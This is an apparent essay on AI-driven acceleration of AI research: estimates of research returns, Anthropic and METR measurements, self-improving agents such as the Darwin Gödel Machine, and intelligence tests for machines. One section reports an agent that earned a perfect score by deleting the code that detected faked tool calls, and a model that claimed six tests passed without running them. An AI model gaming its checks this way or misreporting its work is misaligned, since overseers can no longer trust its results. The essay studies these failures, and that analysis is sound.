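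However, a better researcher may need fewer experiments, and machines could take over code review too. More capable models also bring in more money, which buys more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback loop in their model but expect it to be slower than the one through research. Local opposition can also hinder it, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

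How far thinking can replace experiments is the most important of these questions, and nobody knows the answer. Two of the same researchers had earlier tried to estimate it from how AI companies shifted between research staff and computing as prices changed, but their findings were inconclusive.

It is also unclear whether better algorithms help much without more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models but 2.5 a year in the largest ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, a company whose supply of computers stopped growing would soon get less out of its research. But the pattern may exist because companies expected to have more computers every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without them.

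### Measuring the return

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

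**The return to research** is estimated from past growth. The efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power they need to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1 (β = 1 in the equations above).

The figure for how much ability rises as algorithms improve comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many test results. Tripling the algorithms' efficiency adds about seven points to the score, so a 1 per cent improvement adds about 0.065 points.

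How much greater ability speeds up AI research is unknown. Suppose one extra point on the index makes AI research 15 per cent more productive. Then a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, worth 0.065 points, raises research effort by about 1 per cent. With a return of 1, this brings another 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, which is just enough to keep the process going. If a point adds more than 15 per cent, the process accelerates, and if it adds less, the process dies away unless people keep adding researchers and computers.

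To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed the earlier model gave researchers no help. Anthropic's staff had reported becoming about four times as productive with a more recent model. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold. Meeting it would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

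The paper calls this a rough calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that the efficiency of the whole process of building a model improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With only that change, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would be enough.

Other changes have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff judged their own productivity. In a wider survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before, AI companies need correspondingly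 faster progress to keep the return at 1.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and each extra point has probably been helping researchers more over time, so the current figure could be higher. GPT-5 was much more helpful to researchers than GPT-4, whereas GPT-2 was hardly more useful to them than GPT-1. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They had considered many reasons why one might not last, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

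Naam is more confident that it won't happen soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be slightly less than twice as strong. Much of this gap may come from how much we trust researchers' reports of their own productivity. If we replace Anthropic's fourfold figure with the survey's 1.4 to 2 times, the feedback would have to be 3.6 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

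### How much AI now contributes to AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company went through internal records, including Slack messages, and placed its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

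By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI either led or collaborated closely with people. None of the work was at AL5.

This is a very large change in six months, but it calls for caution because Anthropic rated itself, using its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The score would be inflated if the model overrated work like its own, or if the records described the model's part more fully than the supervisor's.

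The other problem is that Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the original work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed could be higher if Claude also helps people do the other 74 per cent faster, or lower if researchers now give Claude many small jobs that weren't worth doing before, since these would increase its share without bringing much progress.

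Most of the other evidence has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but progress may not have risen by as much. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much the company gets for the money.

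Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that test scores may not reflect how much research AI has automated. They suggest also tracking measures such as the share of the research budget spent on computers and equipment instead of people.

Choosing what to work on is a better test of a researcher than how much code they write. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. The Claude models of 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and in April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did better 64 per cent of the time. This counts against the idea that machines can only carry out instructions. But some decisions in a project matter far more than others, so a model could win most of the comparisons and still choose the wrong project. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which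 reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI research agents' judgment and execution.

The most recent and most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff had extensive access to the company. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, quotes the main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

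According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of it. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its old rate, and AI multiplied that rate by about 1.7.

Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration in AI progress. If METR is right, progress did accelerate at Anthropic. His other arguments are unaffected, because speed can double in any of the three cases at the start of this section. Machines might have doubled the research effort once, with harder problems then offsetting the gain. An explosion requires the faster progress to increase speed further, and one comparison between two periods can't show whether it will.

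There are also doubts about the doubling itself. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Noahpinion points out that METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal index instead of Epoch AI's public one. Whether growth speeds up can depend on the scale, as Hutter's example of the chess scores showed. Hyperdimensional also reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's conclusion about training compute partly answers this, but companies also use computing power for experiments and for running agents.

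Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, looked at costs and found that AI progress has accelerated despite diminishing returns, with each unit of progress costing more than the last. We would expect this if companies were increasing their spending faster than the problems were getting harder. Progress would then stop accelerating when the money ran out, unless AI's own contribution had become large enough by then to replace it.

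*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Better data would at least narrow the range of plausible outcomes. The best test that Cunningham and colleagues propose is for an AI company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much progress each team makes. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

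## How a self-improving program decides that a change is an improvement

A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding, after each rewrite, whether to keep the change. Samuel's draughts program kept a new scoring formula if the formula won enough games. Other programs rely on a proof, a score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) or a person's judgment.

How much such a program improves depends on the test it uses to accept changes and on the quality of the changes proposed. Suppose one proposal in ten is an improvement, and the test passes 90 per cent of improvements and 20 per cent of everything else. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts nine improvements and 18 changes that are not improvements. If half the proposals were improvements, the same test would accept 45 improvements and ten other changes.

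### The General Problem Solver and Eurisko

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver compared its current position with a goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. This test suits a problem like proving a theorem, where the goal is a formula that someone can write down in advance. It suits self-improvement much less well, because nobody can write down the better program in advance, which makes it hard to say how far the current one is from it. This may be partly why Newell and Simon couldn't get the General Problem Solver to improve its own methods.

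Lenat's Eurisko rated its heuristics by how useful they had been and changed them to make new ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained its successes mainly by how it stored ideas. Lenat's earlier program AM had found mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one concept often produced another sensible concept. Heuristics needed much longer code, and small changes nearly always ruined them. Eurisko therefore split each heuristic into many labelled parts, such as when to apply it and what to do. Changing one part usually produced a heuristic that at least made sense.

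On this account, Lenat raised the share of good proposals by choosing a better notation, a choice the program could not have made itself. The account also helps explain why Eurisko did worse at finding heuristics for its own use. Solomonoff reported that Lenat was still optimistic about this in 1985, but a rule for finding rules is slow to test because its value shows only after someone has tried the rules it finds.

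### A rewrite that comes with a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest possible test. His machine, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The searcher also writes possible replacements for the machine's software, including replacements for the searcher itself. The machine runs a replacement only after it has proved a statement of this form:

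expected utility of switching at time *t* > expected utility of not switching at time *t*

Utility could be the total reward the machine will receive in the rest of its lifetime. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the original software, the environment, the resources each action uses and the goal. The machine can add only axioms, conclusions that follow from earlier lines, and readings of its own memory to the proof, so the proof cannot contain an invalid step.

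The guarantee is strong because "not switching" includes continuing to search for something better. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. It finds a replacement that earns 1.5 points an hour but has no proof searcher, so switching would bring 1,500 points in all. Without switching, the machine would search for another 100 hours and then find a program that earns two points an hour, for a total of 100 + 1,800 = 1,900 points. The proof therefore fails, even though the replacement earns more per hour than the current program. A replacement that earns 1.5 points an hour and makes the same discovery at the same time would bring 150 + 1,800 = 1,950 points, so it would qualify.

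Schmidhuber calls such changes "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative, not that the new program is the best possible one. The proof also accounts for how the change affects later changes, so it covers the new program's ability to make further improvements as well as its performance on tasks. Good's argument needed an assessment of both, which a benchmark score doesn't provide.

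The guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent and that people can state the goal as a formula, and it is useful only if the axioms are true. If they misdescribe the hardware, a valid proof can justify a harmful change. If the formula leaves out something people care about, the machine can prove that a change is useful even though it makes that thing worse. For example, a Gödel machine playing draughts with Samuel's reversed sign would adopt changes that it had proved would make it better at losing its pieces.

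Useful proofs are also hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that this shouldn't worry us, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". I think this underestimates people, who often adopt improvements on good evidence without proof. Samuel had no proof that his program should introduce new features less often, but he tried it and the learning became steadier.

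Some changes are easy to prove worthwhile. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine can show that the time saved outweighs the time spent on the change without calculating its exact expected utility. But most improvements to an AI system aren't like this, and even a short proof can take a very long time to find. The initial searcher applies Levin search to proof-writing programs, which gives long programs very little time. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program consists of 20 of them, it gets roughly one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, a computer that performs a billion steps a second will need about three million years. The machine may replace this searcher with a faster one only after finding a proof that it should.

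*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful agents based on language models arrived. This overstates what the agents achieved, because they change themselves without the proof of improvement that a Gödel machine requires.

### Trial instead of proof

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent as the first of these language-model systems. Gödel Agent reads its own code, measures its performance, changes the code while running and repeats the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the development of these systems from Gödel Agent to the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors.

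Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explain why they dropped the requirement to prove that a change is an improvement. Even a change that seems certain to help, such as giving a coding agent a new tool for running tests, might confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained and what it is working on. They therefore let the agent make the change and measured the effect.

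The language model stays fixed, and the system changes only the code around it, which contains the model's instructions, tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the records of its attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system first tests the resulting agent on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real Python projects, only 51 per cent of new agents could. The system tests those that pass on 50 more tasks, and the most promising on 200.

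An agent that can still edit code enters the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. Its score affects how likely the system is to pick it later. The agent doesn't control the archive or the rule for picking from it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent had gone from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it had gone from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

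| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version that always changes the latest working agent is the closest to a program without a test, because it doesn't use the score. It made no progress on Polyglot. The version in which the starting agent makes every change isn't recursive, because the designer never improves, but it still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Recursion seems to account for the other 11. The full system's scores in three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point difference on that benchmark probably isn't luck.

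A stricter rule that always built on the top-scoring agent did about ten points worse on SWE-bench than one that also gave weaker agents a chance. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. Rejecting every drop in score would have removed both, along with the improvements that followed.

The Polyglot gain partly reflects the tasks used for selection. The system chose its agents on 50 tasks, and the best agent scored 38 per cent on those but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks.

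The gain also depended on the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the improved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. In the same kind of experiment on Polyglot, the score rose only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues treat both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot result is very weak evidence.

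### A perfect score for the wrong change

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the agents. When the input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool's command and result as text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

The researchers made the program record markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 for avoiding this and using tools properly. One agent scored 1.67 through changes that reduced the problem. Another scored 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that recorded the markers, so the model could still invent tool results without the check detecting them.

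The researchers had instructed the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from it. They found that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But the agent could still damage the test without seeing the code, because the test depended on records that the agent produced.

### Testing the designer

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that a better coder is also better at redesigning coding agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that this assumption doesn't hold for most other work. An agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. They therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program that can edit both. The program couldn't change the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which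 earlier versions to modify.

The program learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and its score rose from 0 to 71 per cent. An earlier reviewing program written by people scored 63 per cent. But the starting program scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. If the conference had accepted half the papers, correctly formatted guesses would have scored about 50 per cent. Much of the rise may therefore have come from learning to format the answers correctly.

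The same researchers also tested the change-making part directly. They took a version that had developed on paper reviewing and robot training, stopped it from changing further, and had it improve a program for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 attempts it typically raised the grader's accuracy from 0 to 62 per cent, while the original change-making part typically produced no improvement. This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a higher coding score, because it measures how well the program improves another program. However, getting the format right was again part of the task.

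The advantage may not last. After 200 rounds of self-improvement, the version with earlier experience reached 64 per cent and the one without it reached 61 per cent. This difference isn't statistically significant, and the researchers don't claim that improvement was speeding itself up.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent as a designer by the scores of all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, knowing this measure exactly would, under reasonable assumptions, be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the measure depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from those in the archive.

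Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026) tried to improve the proposed changes instead. One failed task may be an accident, so they let an agent compare its work on two tasks, or compare its work with another agent's on the same task. With the same language model and number of tests, their system went from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on a Polyglot subset, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent.

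Liu and colleagues then tried the improved agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that they had not used in the selection. The starting agent scored 16.7 per cent, the Mendel agent 26.7 and the Huxley agent 13.3. The Huxley agent's fall of 3.4 points may well be chance, since it is only two tasks if the subset had 60. But none of its 27-point gain on Polyglot carried over. Liu and colleagues add that their experiments were too expensive to repeat many times, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary.

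### How a worse program wins

A program can also get a high score by luck, without cheating. Suppose the current program solves 50 per cent of all the tasks it might face. It produces ten revisions, each of which would solve only 47 per cent. The system tries each revision on 100 tasks and adopts the one with the highest score if it solves more than 50 of them.

With 100 tasks, luck typically moves a score by about five points. Each revision has a 24 per cent chance of solving at least 51 tasks, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

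1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

The system will almost certainly adopt a worse program. The highest of the ten scores is about 55 on average, so the system records a gain of five points when the program has actually become three points worse. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the highest score in a noisy comparison is usually due partly to luck.

The lucky score also makes later progress harder. If the next revision has to beat 55, a program that really solves 52 per cent of tasks will be rejected about three times in four, even though it is better than both the original and its replacement.

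A larger test solves this particular problem. With 2,000 tasks, the chance of adopting one of the ten bad revisions falls to about 3 per cent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) notes that some systems already guard against noise, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine's increasingly large tests.

*PACE* (2026) measured how often agents using small language models make such mistakes. When the agents adopted every change that seemed to raise the score, they averaged 13 to 21 changes per run. An audit with the randomness turned off found that between 72 and 100 per cent of these weren't improvements. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points on tasks outside the test, while the strongest had no overall loss. When changes had to pass statistical tests, the agents averaged fewer than one per run. This prevented the damage but left the agents no better than when they started.

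A long series of decisions needs more caution than a single one. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for this. Suppose a bad change passes any one trial at most a third of the time, and the system accepts a change only if it passes most of *N* independent trials. To keep the chance of accepting even one bad change in *M* decisions below δ, it is enough that

N ≥ 18 ln(M/δ).

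With a 5 per cent chance of error, a run of 80 decisions needs 133 trials per decision. A run of 8,000 decisions is a hundred times as long but needs only 217 trials per decision, about 1.6 times as many.

Running more trials doesn't help if the benchmark leaves out part of the program's work. Suppose a benchmark covers 90 per cent of that work, and a revision raises the program's success rate by four percentage points on this part but lowers it by 50 points on the remaining 10 per cent. The overall success rate falls by 1.4 points, yet the benchmark score rises, however accurately it is measured. Using the same benchmark repeatedly makes this more likely, because the system gradually selects for whatever raises its score. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* therefore recommends keeping the tasks that guide the changes separate from those used for the final measurement.

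### What each kind of test can certify

Proof works best for small parts of a program. If someone proves that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in half the time, the proof covers every list, including those that no benchmark has tested. For a whole AI system in an open environment, though, people would have to write axioms about the environment and a formula for everything they want, and the proof wouldn't show whether either was right.

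A benchmark can show what share of its tasks one fixed version of a program solved. To apply that result to similar tasks, we need to know that the benchmark tasks weren't used to select the program, and how many versions were tried. The result doesn't automatically apply to the next version. Testing how well the program designs other programs gives some evidence about what it may produce, but even the hyperagent experiment covered only 50 attempts at one new kind of task.

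Only people can say whether a change does what they wanted. A reader could easily see that removing the markers hadn't stopped the invented tool results, even though the score was perfect. Such reviews were practical because a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced 80 agents, or roughly six a day. But reviewers can miss things in a long change, and they can't tell by reading it how the whole program will behave. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Hyperagents* that self-modifying systems could eventually evolve far faster than people can audit them.

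If reviewers can't read every change, they should probably start with changes to the test. A bad change to a tool may lower the score and be discarded, but if the test is changed badly, later mistakes can look like improvements. *Hyperagents* already includes preliminary experiments in which the program changes the rule for choosing parents, and it also suggests letting future systems change how they evaluate themselves.

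## Measuring the ability of unfamiliar machines

Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding because they knew it was a coding agent. But someone who encounters an unfamiliar machine may not know what it was built for, how fast it works, or whether it is more intelligent than a person.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe connected the problem of measuring unfamiliar machines' ability with early theories of an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, they traced the idea from Good through Solomonoff's infinity point to Vinge. They proposed tests for machines at and above the human level, as well as a more everyday use called certification, in which an online service or a joint project would test an unknown program before letting it in. A program that passed could then learn its duties through rewards.

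"Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test" describes a universal test, intended for any kind of system, at any speed and any level of ability. The tester could stop it at any moment and have a rough score, and a longer test would give a better one. The test relies heavily on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which offers a way to say how hard a problem is without counting how many people can solve it. It does not use Good's argument or Solomonoff's growth equations.

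### Why not use an IQ test?

In 2011 IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, then challenged computers to take a specially written set of IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would accept soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that a program had already done quite well on IQ tests in 2003.

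Sanghi and Dowe had produced that program as a third-year undergraduate project. It had about 960 lines of code, including blank lines, and a list of 25,143 words. It could fill in a missing letter or number in a series, and find a prefix or suffix that completes several words. It checked each series against a short list of rules, such as a constant difference (7, 10, 13, 16) or each number being the sum of the previous two plus 2 (0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, then 32). For every other kind of question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn on average. On some tests it scored above 100, the human average.

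A person who can continue these series can usually do many other things, but the program could do almost nothing else. Conversely, people read distorted letters without thinking, and their skill at it is presumably a weak sign of general ability, yet for years websites could keep programs out by asking visitors to read them. How well a question predicts general ability in people is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts it in machines.

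Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object to dropping the questions that machines answer easily. They argue that the remaining questions would only distinguish people from the machines of the time, and that testers would have to replace them every few years as machines improved.

Scoring is another problem. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100, and machines have no such population. If testers set the average of 1,000 programs at 100 and then added 1,000 copies of a very weak program, average performance would fall and every original program would get a higher score without having changed. Testers also can't judge how hard a question is by counting how many machines answer it correctly, because a programmer can easily write a program that gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

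### Difficulty without a population

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a string that repeats "10" half a million times, but printing the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the record itself.

The length of the shortest program that produces a string depends on the programming language. However, a program can include a translator from one language to another, so the lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. This difference matters little for long strings. For a short string, such as a typical test question, the translator may be longer than the string itself, so the choice of language can matter a great deal.

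Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to calculate in general, because some of the shorter candidate programs may run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Leonid Levin's version avoids this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Suppose one program is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, and another is 25 bits long and takes eight steps. With logarithms to base 2, the first scores 20 + 10 = 30 and the second scores 25 + 3 = 28, so Levin's measure uses the second even though it is longer.

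In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure to build the C-test, a set of letter series of known complexity. Two examples are:

- **Complexity 9:** a, d, g, j, … The answer is m.
- **Complexity 12:** a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … The answer is g, because one series runs forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g) and alternates with another that runs backwards (a, z, y, x).

A series can often continue in more than one way. After 1, 2, 4, the next number is 8 if the numbers double and 7 if the differences grow by one. Hernández-Orallo kept only series whose shortest explanation had no alternative of similar complexity, so the right answer depended much less on opinion.

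He used complexities from 7 to 14, since easier series looked trivial and harder ones were a struggle. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, a very good result for a test that nobody had adjusted to fit human answers. But Sanghi and Dowe's program could also solve some of the more complex series and score slightly better than people overall.

The program showed that continuing a series is one ability, which a programmer can supply separately from the rest, but it did not invalidate the mathematical definition of difficulty. A series also stays the same whatever the examinee does, so the examinee can continue it without exploring or planning ahead.

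### Every environment at once

Legg and Hutter's intelligence score uses environments instead of series. At each step the environment shows the agent something and gives it a reward, and the agent chooses an action that may affect what happens next. The score adds up the agent's performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1.

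Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | K | Weight, 2^(−K) | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Complex | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.0125 + 0 = 0.238, and agent B scores 0.125 + 0.056 + 0.004 = 0.185. A ranks higher, even though B does far better in two of the three environments, because the simple environment counts 64 times as much as the complex one.

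The full formula also has this problem. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the sixteen or so simplest environments would have about 95 per cent of the weight, and point out that a genius who was bad at simple things would get a low score. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, contrast this with the C-test, where the tester chooses the difficulty to suit the examinee.

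The result can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. If another language made the third environment the simplest and the first the most complex, their weights would swap, and A would score 0.016 and B 0.308.

Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition, and nobody could use it directly as a test because it covers infinitely many environments, each lasting forever, and *K* cannot be computed. A tester could try a random sample of environments for a limited time, but many of them would be useless. Some give the same reward whatever the agent does, so every agent gets the same score.

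Complexity is only a rough substitute for difficulty, since a complex environment isn't always difficult. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine one with two possible actions at each step, where just one sequence of actions leads to a complicated region and everything else is simple. If the sequence has 20 steps, an agent choosing at random has about one chance in a million of finding it, so in practice the environment is easy. They thought an environment with a short description always looks simple, but Go seems to be a counterexample, since its rules are short and it is very hard to play well. They distinguish learning the rules, which is easy, from playing well, but a test of general ability should presumably measure both.

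### A test that finds the examinee's level

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allowed only environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its later rewards and an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

One of their examples has three buttons and three cells. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball and the third is empty. The agent gains a point for pressing the button that matches the white ball and loses one for pressing the button that matches the black ball. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so an agent that always presses the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing either of the other buttons averages −0.25, and pressing at random averages zero. An agent that has worked out the rule averages 1.

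The test begins with the simplest environments and allows a millionth of a second in each. After every round the time limit rises by half, and the difficulty is multiplied by 1 + *r*/2, where *r* is the average reward in that round. If an agent at difficulty 8 earns 0.5, it moves up to 10. If it then earns −0.4, it goes back to 8. The agent never sees the same environment twice, so it can't succeed by memory alone.

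A person would miss the early rounds completely, but the first 35 take only about three seconds altogether. The next round lasts about a second and a half, and eleven rounds later a round lasts two minutes. A fast program would have started scoring long before a person could, so the tester doesn't need to know the examinee's speed in advance.

Some other details prevent cheating. An agent could act at random until it had a positive average and then stop, so the scoring ignores a growing share of its actions once it has stopped. If it makes one lucky move after a second and sits out the rest of a 100-second round, it scores nothing. An agent might also try to return to easy environments by failing on purpose. But the difficulty falls in proportion to the negative reward, so the agent must lose a lot of points to lower it by much.

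The final score is the average reward over all the rounds, which seems an odd choice for an adaptive test. If the difficulty settles where an agent's gains and losses roughly cancel, weak and strong agents will both average close to zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected capable agents to stay above zero because even very complex environments contain many simple patterns. They also suggested looking at how the results changed with difficulty, but only as extra information. The difficulty an agent reaches would probably measure its ability better than its average reward does.

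Speed can still affect the result, since a slow agent gets fewer useful rounds in a test of fixed length. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore suggested following up with a version of the test that ignores time. An agent that does badly on the timed test and well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent.

### Twenty people against a simple algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and updates its estimates as it goes.

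The examinee moved around a space of three to nine connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, each moved in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind and Evil left negative ones, but nobody told the examinee which was which. The test had seven rounds, with 20 moves in the smallest space and 80 in the largest.

People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, with nothing like a skull and crossbones to identify Evil. Q-learning received the same information as a string of digits. Insa Cabrera explains in his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), that the screen didn't show a running total because a bad one might discourage some people and make others try harder.

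The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 20 people, the trial could also have missed a real human advantage of up to about 0.05. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns. Even a rough measure of complexity, based on how far a computer could compress the pattern, had a correlation with scores of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

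Conditions favoured Q-learning because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings and chosen one that suited this type of environment. However, people could carry what they had learned from one round to the next.

Insa Cabrera's thesis also includes a comparison that helps explain the result. In one space with eight cells, he tested a simple rule that moved to Good's cell if it could reach it, and otherwise moved at random while avoiding Evil. The rule learned nothing, but it averaged nearly 0.5. Q-learning reached about 0.625 after thousands of moves, and a program that could see Good's and Evil's next moves reached about 0.83. If an examinee mostly needs to follow Good, human intelligence can't add much.

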